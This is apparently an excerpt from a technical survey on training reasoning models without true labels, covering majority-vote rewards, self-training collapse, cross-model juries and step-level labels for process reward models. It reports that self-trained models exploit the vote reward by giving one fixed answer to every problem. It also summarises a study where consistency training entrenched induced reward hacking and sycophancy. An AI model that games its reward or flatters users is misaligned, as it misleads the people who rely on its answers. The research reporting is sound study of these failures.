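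The size of the majority can also help to select training problems. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 mathematics problems and had the model write more. It kept a new problem only if the majority's share of the votes fell between a lower and an upper bound, which removed problems that were too easy or too hard to learn from. Without this rule, the model learned to exploit the reward. With it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on 500 MATH problems (MATH-500) after three rounds. After one round, it had reached 48.6%, compared with 49.7% for one round of training on 7,500 problems with true labels.

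How much a model gains from the majority vote depends heavily on how training uses it. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained and tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the same 83 competition problems with several methods, none of which used the answers in training. The model got 66.0% of its samples right before training, 66.5% after fine-tuning on majority traces, 70.3% with the vote as a reward, and 76.5% with their own method. Their method shows one of the majority's solutions to a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained doesn't see that solution, but learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities throughout its own attempts.

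They also varied what the frozen copy was given. With only the majority answer, accuracy reached 69.5%, and with a solution to a different problem it reached 69.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from the reasoning in the majority's solutions, which is decent evidence that these traces contain something useful. The steps may still be invalid, since nobody checked them. A copy given solutions verified against the true answer scored only slightly higher on these problems, at 76.9%, but much higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 62.5% against 54.6%.

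Gkountouras and colleagues then sorted 1,493 cases from three models by the state of the vote before training.

| Majority answer | Share of the votes | Cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Right | Less than half | 239 | +21.5 |
| Wrong | Less than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong | At least half | 41 | −3.0 |

Relying on agreement among samples helps most when the right answer is the most common one but many individual samples get it wrong. It does harm when most samples agree on a wrong answer, which happened in fewer than 3% of these cases.

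### Early gains and later collapse

Training in these experiments was short. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for much longer, using reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the only source of labels. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the vote among those solutions set the reward, so the pseudo-labels changed as the model did. They tested the model on competition problems that weren't in the training data.

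At its best, the self-trained model scored about twice as high as before training. When it trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, its peak matched that of a model trained on true labels. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, the two models improved equally fast at first. The self-trained model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final score, and then got much worse. It declined in the same way on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

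The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. This strategy maximizes the reward, because the samples of a model that answers 7 to every problem always agree. The reward also provides no signal to change the strategy, since identical rewards make every advantage zero.

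The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of DAPO with true labels and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. This worked well, since performance peaked at about the same step on every test set, but it requires some known answers.
- **Fixing the pseudo-labels.** They took the votes from the original model and never updated them. Training was stable and about as accurate as with updated votes. A model can't earn more by answering 7 to everything when the labels don't change, though the original model's mistakes remain in them.
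- **Using easier problems.** They trained on the third of DAPO with the largest majorities. Over three passes the model didn't collapse, and it did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true labels.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, blame the collapse on the tokens of the final answer. An ordinary update directly makes those tokens more likely, so the model can increase its reward without changing its reasoning. They trained only on the rest of the trace and replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the share of samples that gave the same answer. Training stayed stable, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary voting and 43.9% for true labels. These averages understate the advantage of stability because they use the best saved version of methods that collapsed late in training. Excluding the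 answer tokens blocks the easiest shortcut, but a fluent trace that reaches a popular wrong answer still earns a high reward.

### Why training can survive wrong votes

Voting works surprisingly well early on. A vote can only return the answer that a model already favours, yet self-trained models learn to solve problems that their majority used to get wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by considering the whole batch of problems behind each update rather than each problem separately.

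All the problems in a batch change the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem, and the rest comes from the others. A single wrong label therefore has little effect, and wrong labels do serious damage only if they push the model in a common direction. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to the number of problems, while unrelated errors grow only with the square root of that number, so making the batch four times as large halves the relative size of the error.

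For very large batches, they derive a limit on the ratio between the misdirected part of the update and the update from true labels:

ε × (sₑ / s_g) × √(ρₑ / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority, sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the true-label update for one problem, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the true-label updates align across problems. If the errors do not align across problems, ρₑ is zero and so is the limit, however many votes are wrong.

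To test this, they computed the updates that different labels would produce from the same responses and measured the cosine between them. A cosine of 1 means two updates point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. After they corrected for the limited number of problems, the cosine between the majority-vote and true-label updates was about 1 in all five models they examined.

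They then corrupted the true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct.

| Labels | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Random errors | 30.8% | 1.04 |
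| Errors by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

The contrast at 20% is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. The result for random errors is less informative, because it follows algebraically that flipping labels at random shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. The more important finding is that majority-vote errors behave like random ones. In Qwen3-4B-Base, their updates were no more aligned across problems than those from a random reward, even after 10 and 20 steps of training.

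The explanation accounts for single updates better than whole training runs. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch didn't close the gap. The errors at different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than they would by chance.

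The collapse may begin with that small alignment, but the experiment was far too short to show it. When a model gives the same answer to every problem, its errors clearly share a direction, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when errors do. Their theory doesn't explain how a model goes from making scattered errors to giving one answer every time.

The evidence on fixed pseudo-labels is also mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one but reproduced much less of the update that true labels would give. In longer runs by Shafayat and colleagues, fixed votes did about as well as updated ones and prevented collapse. Updated labels may give a better signal at each step but make the run less stable.

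### Voting across different models

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Other models are one source of such evidence, since models with different training may make different mistakes.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers then each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions, and Liu selected the solution whose answer matched the most of theirs. On the 2024 AIME, the selected solution was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the 12 solutions, a difference of only six problems out of 30. Accuracy also rose from 95.2% to 96.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.3% to 35.9% on GPQA, though the GPQA gain could be chance.

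Part of the improvement could come from having models on the panel that are better at math, not from their independence. Liu tested this by comparing mixed panels with panels of repeated samples from one model, averaging the single-model results over the same models so that individual accuracy was equal. Independence clearly helped on the 2024 AIME, a small test, where mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better. It made little difference on the 2025 AIME and GPQA, where the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

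The models were also less independent than their separate origins might suggest. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different families. Liu gives a formula for the chance that all *M* members of a panel agree on the same wrong answer:

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

In this formula, *p* is the chance that a member solves a given problem, *s* is the chance that a member that fails gives the most common wrong answer, and E is the average over problems. Extra members reduce the risk, but slowly if failing members tend to give the same wrong answer or if some problems are too hard for every member.

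When all four models on a panel agreed, their answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question. Liu read the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel was wrong. Two were grading mistakes. In one of the genuine errors, all four models gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram. Such an error can come from a convention that every model has learned, so a more diverse panel may not catch it.

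Liu also used agreement to select training data. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems, and Liu fine-tuned it on up to two solutions per problem whose answers matched a label. The label was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. Liu then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points.

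| Model in training | Own majority | Consensus of other models | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |

For the small model, cross-model agreement recovered most of the benefit of using true answers, while agreement among its own samples recovered about a quarter. For the larger model, self-agreement worked as well as cross-model agreement. Liu's explanation is that a weak model's samples repeat its systematic errors, while a stronger model's samples are already reliable.

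The other models may also have helped the small one because they were more capable. Two of them had seven billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the model in training. Labels from a stronger model should help a weak one even if the two models' errors overlap, and the advantage should disappear once the model in training catches up, as it did here. Liu ran each condition only once, so differences of less than a point can't be distinguished from noise. The results support using outside models to label data for a weak model, but they don't show that independence is the reason it works.

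### Confident agreement on wrong answers

The main objection to all these methods is that samples agree on the worst errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often this happens in finance. They took 200 questions from each of four sets, three based on professional exams and one requiring calculations from financial tables. For each question, they made three variants of up to ten kinds, such as rewording it, translating it or shuffling the options. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. The researchers scored consistency from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the same answer every time.

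Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8, a common cut-off for filters based on agreement. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so raising the cut-off hardly helped.

About 90% of all answers passed the cut-off, so if consistency carried no information, about 90% of the wrong answers would have passed too, rather than 60%. The published counts give an error rate of 5.8% among consistent answers and 34% among inconsistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the overall error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. Agreement is therefore a useful signal, but a filter that relies on it leaves most of the errors, and more sampling won't remove them.

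Using a second model didn't solve the problem either. On questions that both models answered, they shared 159 confident errors, but would have shared only about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some of this overlap would be expected if certain questions are hard for all models, but it makes agreement between the two less reassuring whatever the cause.

These results look much worse than those of Gkountouras and colleagues, where only 41 of 379 wrong majority answers (11%) had at least half the votes. But the two studies define agreement differently. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether an answer stayed the same when the question was changed, rather than whether repeated samples for the same question agreed. The models also differ, and a strong model makes fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be stable misunderstandings.

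Wrong answers coincide more easily when a question has a short list of options, but they can also coincide when answers are free-form. In the financial study, the set with free-form numerical answers had the largest share of confident errors, at 271 of 327 wrong answers (83%). Agreement is more trustworthy in competition mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another, than in subjects where models share a convention or misread the question in the same way.

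### When consistency reinforces bad behaviour

Models can be consistent in their behaviour as well as their answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when developers train a model that already behaves badly to agree with itself. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

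- **Reward hacking**, such as writing code that passes only the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful output, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly more generally.
- **Spurious correlations**, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambience.
- **Sycophancy**, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

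This gave them 108 faulty models. In 602 runs, they then applied seven kinds of consistency training and compared the fault before and after. Five of the methods had the model label new examples itself, for instance by choosing the most confident of three responses or keeping a response only if it agreed with one in another format. The other two trained the model directly to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt.

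Emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlations decreased in 50%, the rate expected by chance. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% and usually increased. One of the direct methods reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19.

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the fault is. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many ways, so consistency training had no single habit to reinforce. The sycophantic models, by contrast, followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. This resembles majority voting, in which the most common answer wins whether or not it's right.

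In a control experiment, some models generated one response per prompt and were trained on it without any selection. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment still decreased, so much of that benefit seems to come from training on self-generated text, not from consistency. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident response and by 7.8 when it revised its own draft. Selection and revision therefore seem to make sycophancy worse. Selecting responses with a separate reward model had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to self-agreement.

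The seven methods didn't include plain majority voting on answers, and the researchers had created all the faults deliberately, so the results justify testing for entrenchment in vote-based training but don't measure it. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards.

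## How are single reasoning steps labelled, and how are doubtful labels removed?

Training a process reward model requires a label for each step of a trace, because agreement on a final answer doesn't show which step is wrong. People can label the steps, a language model can judge them, or a program can estimate the labels by having a model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. These sources make different mistakes, and developers often keep only the labels on which two of them agree.

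### Labels from people

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and annotators marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress, and any other step is negative. In the ticket problem, "4 × 15 = 60" would be positive, "the friends have a 100-euro note" neutral, and "4 × 15 = 50" negative. Annotators saw the right answer but no reference solution, because a solution might have biased them towards one approach. Before the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

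PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their current reward model, because the model must have missed at least one mistake in each. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, so the dataset has relatively few solutions that reach it through flawed reasoning.

In most of the dataset, labelling stops at the first negative step. This kept costs down and avoided having to label later steps that depend on an earlier mistake. For example, if a trace wrongly says that four tickets cost 50 euros, it is unclear how to label the next step, "100 − 50 = 50", because the subtraction is correct but uses a wrong input.

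Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, avoided the question in the same way. Their benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models, and the task is to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

F1 is the harmonic mean of E, the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first wrong step, and C, the share of sound solutions it accepts. A model that accepts every solution scores 0. A model that finds the first wrong step in 4% of flawed solutions and accepts 95% of sound ones scores only 7.7 out of 100.

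In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers contain a faulty step, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions come from open models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Experts don't always agree on these labels. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions under this rule. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 66.7% of those from GSM8K but only 47.8% of those from the harder Omni-MATH. Human labels are therefore less certain on hard problems, and their benchmark leaves out the solutions that experts disagreed on most.

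Some disagreements are about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that translates each step into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and labels the step according to whether Lean accepts it. These labels mark the first step without a justification, even if the step is true, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Translation can also cause incorrect labels. In one example, Lean rejected a sound step because the translated line used a theorem name that the installed library didn't recognize.

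### Labels from continuations

To avoid the cost of human annotation, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used Monte Carlo step estimation. They cut a solution off after the step in question and had a model, called the completer, write *N* continuations from there. A program then compared each final answer aⱼ with the known answer a*. There are two ways to turn the result into a label:

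- Hard label: 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0
- Soft label: (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) / *N*

Suppose that a trace for the ticket problem begins with "4 × 15 = 50", and the completer continues from there eight times.

| Continuations | Next steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Subtract 50 from 100 correctly | 50 |
| 2 | Notice that 4 × 15 is 60 and subtract that instead | 40 |
| 1 | Write "100 − 50 = 40" | 40 |

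Three of the eight continuations reach the right answer, so the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1. The hard label is a false positive, since the step is wrong. Two of the three continuations correct the mistake and the other makes a second mistake that cancels it, but all three count equally towards both labels.

The opposite error, a false negative, occurs when a step is right but the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. If all eight continuations fail, both labels are 0. Monte Carlo estimation therefore measures a particular model's chance of succeeding from a given point. That chance depends on the model, but 4 × 15 = 50 is wrong whichever model continues from it. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compare the result to a value model, which predicts future success, rather than to a model that checks the current step.

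More continuations don't solve the problem for hard labels. If each continuation independently has a chance *p* of reaching the right answer, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a step is labelled 1 when any continuation reaches the correct answer, sampling more continuations reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A wrong step from which each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer (*p* = 0.1) has a 34% chance of being labelled 1 with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. For a right step that a weak completer can finish 30% of the time, the chance of a mistaken 0 falls from 24% with four continuations to 6% with eight.

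Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human labels on 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations and less accurate beyond that. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as continuations were added, though reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well. The method takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 more generations.

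Labels that predict success can be useful for training even when they misjudge individual steps. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward model.

The method also works outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to models that write software tests. Human reviewers checked 450 of the labels and changed 46, or about 10%. Because they were correcting existing labels, they may have been more likely to agree with them than if they had labelled from scratch.

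### Labels from a judge, and the Qwen comparison

A language model acting as a judge is given the problem and the solution, and labels each step as correct or incorrect. Because it assesses each step directly, it can catch a mistake that a later step repairs, but it can also miss errors or apply a vague standard inconsistently.

*PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B to judge steps from models that search for documents before answering. The research team labelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. Frontier models also audited the labels. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The low figure is partly due to the standard for reasoning steps, which was whether they gave "new useful information". Reasoning steps also made up only a tenth of the audit.

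In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources of labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation with eight continuations and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. They trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels and another on 264,000 examples from PRM800K. The first five numeric columns below are ProcessBench F1 scores. The last is the average accuracy on seven other tests when the reward model picked one of eight solutions to each problem.

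| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. The human-labelled solutions were also different, and OpenAI had chosen them for their convincing mistakes, which may explain part of the advantage. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is more direct because both were applied to the same solutions.

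The order is reversed in the last column. Monte Carlo labels predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, which is also what this test measures. But the differences are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three, at 66.2%. Picking right answers is a poor test of whether a reward model can recognize valid steps.

The two automatic labelling methods also led to different errors on OlympiadBench. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, as would be expected if completers often failed after correct steps. The model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 24.7% of the flawed ones.

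### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues combined the Monte Carlo labels with the judge's labels by keeping a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filtering left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. A reward model trained on the remaining examples was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

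The filter reduced the amount of training data but not the labelling work, because both methods first had to label every solution. It matched the judge with 40% of the data, but this doesn't prove that filtering by agreement helped, since a random 40% of the judge's labels might have done as well.

The 7-billion-parameter model that the team released, trained on about 1.5 million filtered examples, provides better evidence. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. The Monte Carlo labels probably contributed something that the judge lacked, although specialized mathematical training may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 as a judge, so a better judge may help more than filtering the labels of a weaker one.

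Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels performed about equally well on an unfiltered set of three million examples, but hard labels were clearly better after consensus filtering halved the set. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a sound step on a hard problem shouldn't get a low score just because the completer often fails. Soft labels estimated from eight continuations are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the true chance of success is 0.5.

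They also tested how many of the eight continuations should succeed before a step counts as right. Performance fell as they raised the threshold, and the best rule was to accept a step if at least one continuation succeeded. This rule accepts many wrong steps that a continuation later corrected, but a stricter rule would reject more sound steps on hard problems, which seems to have hurt performance more.

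By contrast, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, trained a reward model to predict how many continuations would succeed, then scored each step by the predicted probability of reaching a minimum number. They did this so that hallucinated reasoning that happened to reach the right answer would not inflate the score. Much of their work was on multiple-choice logic questions, where this risk is larger. With four options, eight random guesses include the right answer about 90% of the time, so a single success is almost no evidence that the step was sound.

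### Agreement between a weak and a strong completer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, compared Monte Carlo labels from two completers instead of adding a judge. In one example, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with these factors and gets a fraction. A strong completer replaces them with 19 and 7, because 13 and 10 wouldn't give squares of whole numbers, and reaches the right answer, 205. The strong completer's hard label would therefore mark the wrong factorization as correct.

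A weak completer tends to fail even when the steps before it are correct, and a strong one tends to repair wrong steps. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only the steps that both completers labelled the same way. On solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, the labels they agreed on were 94.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the weak completer's labels overall and 83.4% for the strong one's.

These figures look less impressive for the individual completers because most steps are right anyway. Annotators marked 76% of the steps in PRM800K positive and 12% neutral. If the sample was similar, labelling every step as right would have been 76% to 88% accurate, depending on whether neutral steps counted as right. The accuracy after filtering is above this range, but the sample was small.

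Better labels improved results only slightly. Athena's reward model is for problems with images as well as text, and Wang and colleagues tested it by having it choose one of eight solutions. In the simplest version of the experiment, training on 5,000 filtered examples gave an accuracy of 74.1% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, compared with 73.1% for 5,000 random examples. In the full version, 5,000 filtered examples gave 75.2%, and 300,000 unfiltered examples gave 75.5%.

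Labelling the smaller set took about 45 times less computation, mostly because it had fewer examples. The random set shows that a small amount of unfiltered data also works fairly well. The filter itself improved accuracy by about one point.

### Continuations that correct the step

Another approach is to account for repaired mistakes before calculating the label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the continuation was counted as a failure for that step, even though its final answer was right.

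In the ticket example, this would count the two continuations that noticed the mistake as failures, reducing the soft label from 3/8 to 1/8. The continuation with two cancelling errors would still count as a success because it never corrects the first error, so the hard label would remain 1. The method therefore removes false positives that come from explicit correction, but not those that come from luck.

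Xie and colleagues compared the labels they made with seven completers to human labels from PRM800K. Relabelling raised accuracy from between 61% and 67% to between 67% and 71%, so at least 29% of the labels were still wrong. It had a larger effect on training, raising the average ProcessBench F1 of a 7-billion-parameter reward model from 30.4 to 44.3.

They then trained the model for several more rounds to correct the remaining errors, especially correct steps after which the completer had failed. In each round, they replaced a step's label with the model's score if the two differed by more than a set threshold. This raised the F1 on ProcessBench to 57.4, about the same as the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. The approach assumes that a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong, but the model may be confidently wrong instead, in which case replacing the label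 reinforces its mistake. The higher F1 is good evidence that the corrections helped more than they hurt in this case.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build the possibility of repair into the reward model. For each step *t*, the model predicts a break probability αₜ, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, the chance that it resolves an earlier error. The probability gₜ that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

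gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

Validity starts at g₀ = 1. If a trace begins with "4 × 15 = 50" and the break probability is 0.9, validity falls to 0.1. If the next step is "No, 4 × 15 is 60", with a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.8, validity rises to 0.81. A model can't learn about such recoveries from labels that stop at the first error, so Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of labels for whole solutions. Their model outperformed the Qwen team's consensus-filtered one by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% when providing rewards for reinforcement learning.

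A trace can have a high final validity even if some of its steps were wrong. The trace in this example ends up valid, but its first step is a major mistake under the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, because the solver had to undo it. A developer would keep the trace to reward successful self-correction, or remove it if they wanted only clean worked solutions.

This choice matters more for models that reason at length and often check their own work. When Wang and colleagues used one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as the strong completer, more than 98% of steps were labelled correct based on its continuations. Hard labels carry little information when the completer can recover from almost any mistake. Relabelling might help, but Xie and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5 completers, which aren't long-reasoning models.

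### Errors that agreement leaves behind

The *Athena* experiments also show when agreement fails, because Wang and colleagues tried pairs of similar completers. If the labels of two completers have accuracies *a* and *b*, and their accuracy where they agree is *c*, the share of steps on which they agree is

(*a* + *b* − 1) / (2*c* − 1)

This follows because each label is either right or wrong, provided all three accuracies refer to the same steps. The last two columns below are calculated this way from the published accuracies.

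| Completers | Separate accuracies | Accuracy where they agree | Steps kept | Steps both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak | 78.2%, 80.1% | 82.3% | 90% | 16% |
| Two strong | 83.4%, 84.7% | 85.6% | 96% | 14% |
| Weak and strong | 78.2%, 83.4% | 94.1% | 70% | 4% |

As with votes across models, a second labeller helps mainly when it fails for different reasons than the first. Where the two strong completers agreed, their labels were 85.6% accurate, barely better than either alone. Independent errors would have given about 97%, but the two mostly made the same mistakes. Where the weak and strong completers agreed, accuracy was close to the 95% expected from independent errors. Adding more completers gave no significant improvement.

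Filtering with the weak and strong completers also discarded about 30% of the steps, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. With hard labels, the two completers' labels generally match when the weak one can reach the right answer from a step, or when the strong one can't. The filter therefore tends to remove right steps that only a strong model can build on and wrong steps that a strong model can repair, which leaves fewer difficult cases for training the reward model.

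Consensus filtering probably has a similar bias. Solutions to harder problems tend to be longer, so there are more places where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels can differ on the first error. Experts in the ProcessBench study also agreed less often on harder problems, so losing some of these solutions may be unavoidable.

Flawed positives are a particular problem for consensus filtering. The policy model has already reached the right answer once after the wrong step, so at least one of eight continuations from that step is likely to reach it again, which makes the hard label 1. If the judge detects the error, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the example. If the judge misses it, they agree and the filter keeps the flawed solution as an example of sound reasoning. A flawed positive usually passes the filter with a correct label only if every continuation from its wrong step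 fails.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tested how mislabelled examples affect a method that learns step scores from whole-solution labels. The researchers replaced some correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled "correct". ProcessBench F1 tended to fall as the share of replacements grew, although the method tolerated some noise.

A reward model trained on consensus-filtered data can still recognize flawed positives, because it can learn what errors look like from solutions with wrong answers. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model found the first wrong step in about half of the flawed positives in ProcessBench, even though the filter used on its training data would have discarded or mislabelled most such solutions.

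## How are the traces that train a reward model selected?

Developers can train a generative reward model on examples of good judgement, but preference datasets rarely contain any because they record only which of two responses people preferred, not why. Developers therefore have a model write judgement traces and discard those that reach the wrong verdict. Many of the remaining traces give poor reasons for the right verdict, so developers also need a rule for choosing among them.

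### A pipeline for judgement traces

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, built such a rule into a pipeline for training a generative reward model. They started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and a dataset of about 80,000 preference comparisons. The pipeline has six steps:

1. They trained QwQ-32B with GRPO, rewarding it only for choosing the preferred response. They skipped comparisons on which its samples were all right or all wrong, where every advantage would be zero anyway.
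2. The resulting model, QwQ-Zero, wrote several judgement traces for each comparison.
3. They removed every trace with a wrong verdict.
4. From the remaining traces for each comparison, they kept the one with the highest R* score, which depends on token probabilities.
5. They fine-tuned the original QwQ-32B, not QwQ-Zero, on the selected traces.
6. They had the fine-tuned model judge each comparison several times and collected those it got wrong at least once. They then ran GRPO again on these hard cases, with the same reward as before.

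Only the fourth step looks beyond the verdict. For a trace *R* with L_R tokens and a verdict *a* with L_a tokens, the score is

R* = (1/L_R) Σᵢ pᵢ × (1/L_a) Σⱼ qⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token *i* of the trace when generating it, and qⱼ is the same for token *j* of the verdict. R* is the mean token probability of the trace multiplied by that of the verdict. Chen and colleagues call the first factor "self-consistency", though it involves no vote among samples, and the second "validity", though it doesn't test whether any step is valid.

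One of their examples is a user who asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. Response A gives four to five years for the education. Response B is more detailed but contradicts itself, giving two to three years and then a requirement that takes about five. Suppose that QwQ-Zero writes two traces that both prefer A:

| Reason for preferring A | Mean probability, trace | Mean probability, verdict | R* |
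|---|---|---|---|
| A cites an official source (it doesn't) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B contradicts itself about the education | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

R* selects the first trace, whose reason is invented, because the model wrote it more confidently. The numbers are hypothetical, but the formula allows this result.

### Does R* reduce hallucination?

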